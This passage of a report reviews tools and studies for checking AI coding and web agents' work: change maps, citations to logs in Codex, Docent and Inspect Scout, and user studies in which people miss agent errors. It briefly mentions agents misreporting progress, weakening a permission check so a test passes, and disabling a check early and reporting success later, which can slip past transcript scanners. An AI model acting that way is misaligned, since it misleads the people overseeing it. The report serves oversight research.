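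Luo and colleagues don't report how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong. But reviewers with the map reported 1,994 possible problems, compared with 1,945 for those with only the diff, so they didn't do better just by commenting more. The 40% is less certain than the 30% because it is based on only 51 problems. Reviews with the map also cost more, typically $1.13–2.06 compared with $0.36–0.56 for the diff alone.

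A map can also direct attention away from other problems. In one of the six combinations of coding model and review tool, the review with the map and the diff-only review both found 71 problems, but the map review found 58 others and the diff-only review found 28 others. Reviewers who begin with the agent's account of its work should therefore also read the code independently.

### Summaries that cite an agent's log

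When an agent finishes, the user usually reads its final message, not the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the two in 5,851 real coding sessions with 355,942 logged actions. The final messages referred to about one action in eleven. They also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. This is worrying, although reports overall weren't biased toward the plan.

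The figure of one in eleven reflects the length of the final messages more than their honesty. Each claim could match at most one action, so "I updated four files" counts as one. On average, a final message had about four claims and a session had about 65 actions, so the figure could not have been much higher. The last message of a long session may also cover only the last request. The researchers tried to measure false claims too, but their automatic judge did badly when checked against human coding, so they drew no conclusions from its results.

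Most of the unmentioned actions are probably harmless, since an agent that opens 40 files doesn't need to list them. A list of all unmentioned actions would be less useful than a list of unmentioned hunks, but software could list just the important ones. Only 1,148 of the actions, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a whole folder. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for a person to check each one.

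Several tools now include source links in reports about what agents did. OpenAI's coding agent Codex cites files and terminal output, the text that a command prints when it runs. *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) includes the instructions the model received at launch. Each citation must give a file path or the identifier of a piece of terminal output, followed by line numbers. The agent should cite files for claims about code changes and terminal output for claims about tests. OpenAI also trained the model to provide these citations so that users could check its work.

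The instructions require correct line numbers, which suggests that the model writes them itself and could get them wrong. Software could catch some of these mistakes by comparing the cited lines with the hunks. The format also refers to lines in a file rather than a diff, so a line that the agent deleted has no number to cite.

The instructions tell Codex to put citations in its reply to the user but not in the pull request's description, so a colleague who reviews the pull request on GitHub may not see the links.

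A link to a test result is good evidence that the test passed, but it doesn't show what the test covers. In the export example, the export test passes because the agent weakened the permission check, but the agent could still truthfully write that the test passes and cite the line that proves it.

Other tools, such as Docent from the research organisation Transluce, summarise many agent runs at once. Docent can investigate why one version of a model does worse than another and write a report that cites the runs behind each claim. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the tool works in steps, and each step can cite only the items it receives directly. If the last step receives only summaries from earlier steps, it can't cite the original runs, so the reader has to trace the claim back through the *reading plan*, which records the steps.

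Inspect Scout is an open-source tool that Meridian Labs built with the UK AI Security Institute. The institute uses agent transcripts to learn, among other things, whether a model misreports its progress. A user asks a question, such as whether a faulty test environment stopped the agent from finishing, and a language model answers it for each transcript. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* explains how the answers link to numbered messages in the transcript. These links work much like those in Anthropic's Citations feature, which point to sentences. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a similar tool that returns message numbers with a justification and a confidence score.

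These links are less precise than links to a hunk, because one message can contain pages of terminal output. Scout also splits a transcript that is too long for the model and examines the parts separately. If an agent disables a check early on and reports success much later, the two events may end up in different parts. A user can have another model combine the answers, but that model works from the explanations, not the full log.

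Citations may improve answers as well as make them easier to check. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that models sometimes report content that clearly isn't in a transcript, and that requiring them to cite the relevant section helps reduce this. The paper gives no figures for the improvement. It also recommends checking some transcripts the model didn't flag.

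Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lets users compare the model's answers with human labels. This comparison measures the model's accuracy, but not whether people who follow the links can tell when the model is wrong. OpenAI's Codex announcement and Transluce's Docent documentation don't report testing this either.

### How well people find errors in an agent's work

The closest evidence comes from an agent that uses websites. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants used an interface that listed the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One participant asked the agent for a pizza and later read in the log that it had put three items in the shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. The log was a poor source for what had happened,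 even though it accurately showed what the agent had reported.

The second study compared three ways of presenting a finished task. People found the most errors when the interface listed the task's requirements, fewer with citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old interface. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, the SymGen study found the same pattern for links to basketball statistics, with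 more speed, more confidence and about the same accuracy.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found the same overconfidence in programming tasks. In the study, 36 people worked with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any obvious sign. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some saw the evidence but misinterpreted it. The study didn't test links. A link to the relevant log line might help the last group, but the log contains such a line only if someone has run a test that exposes the defect.
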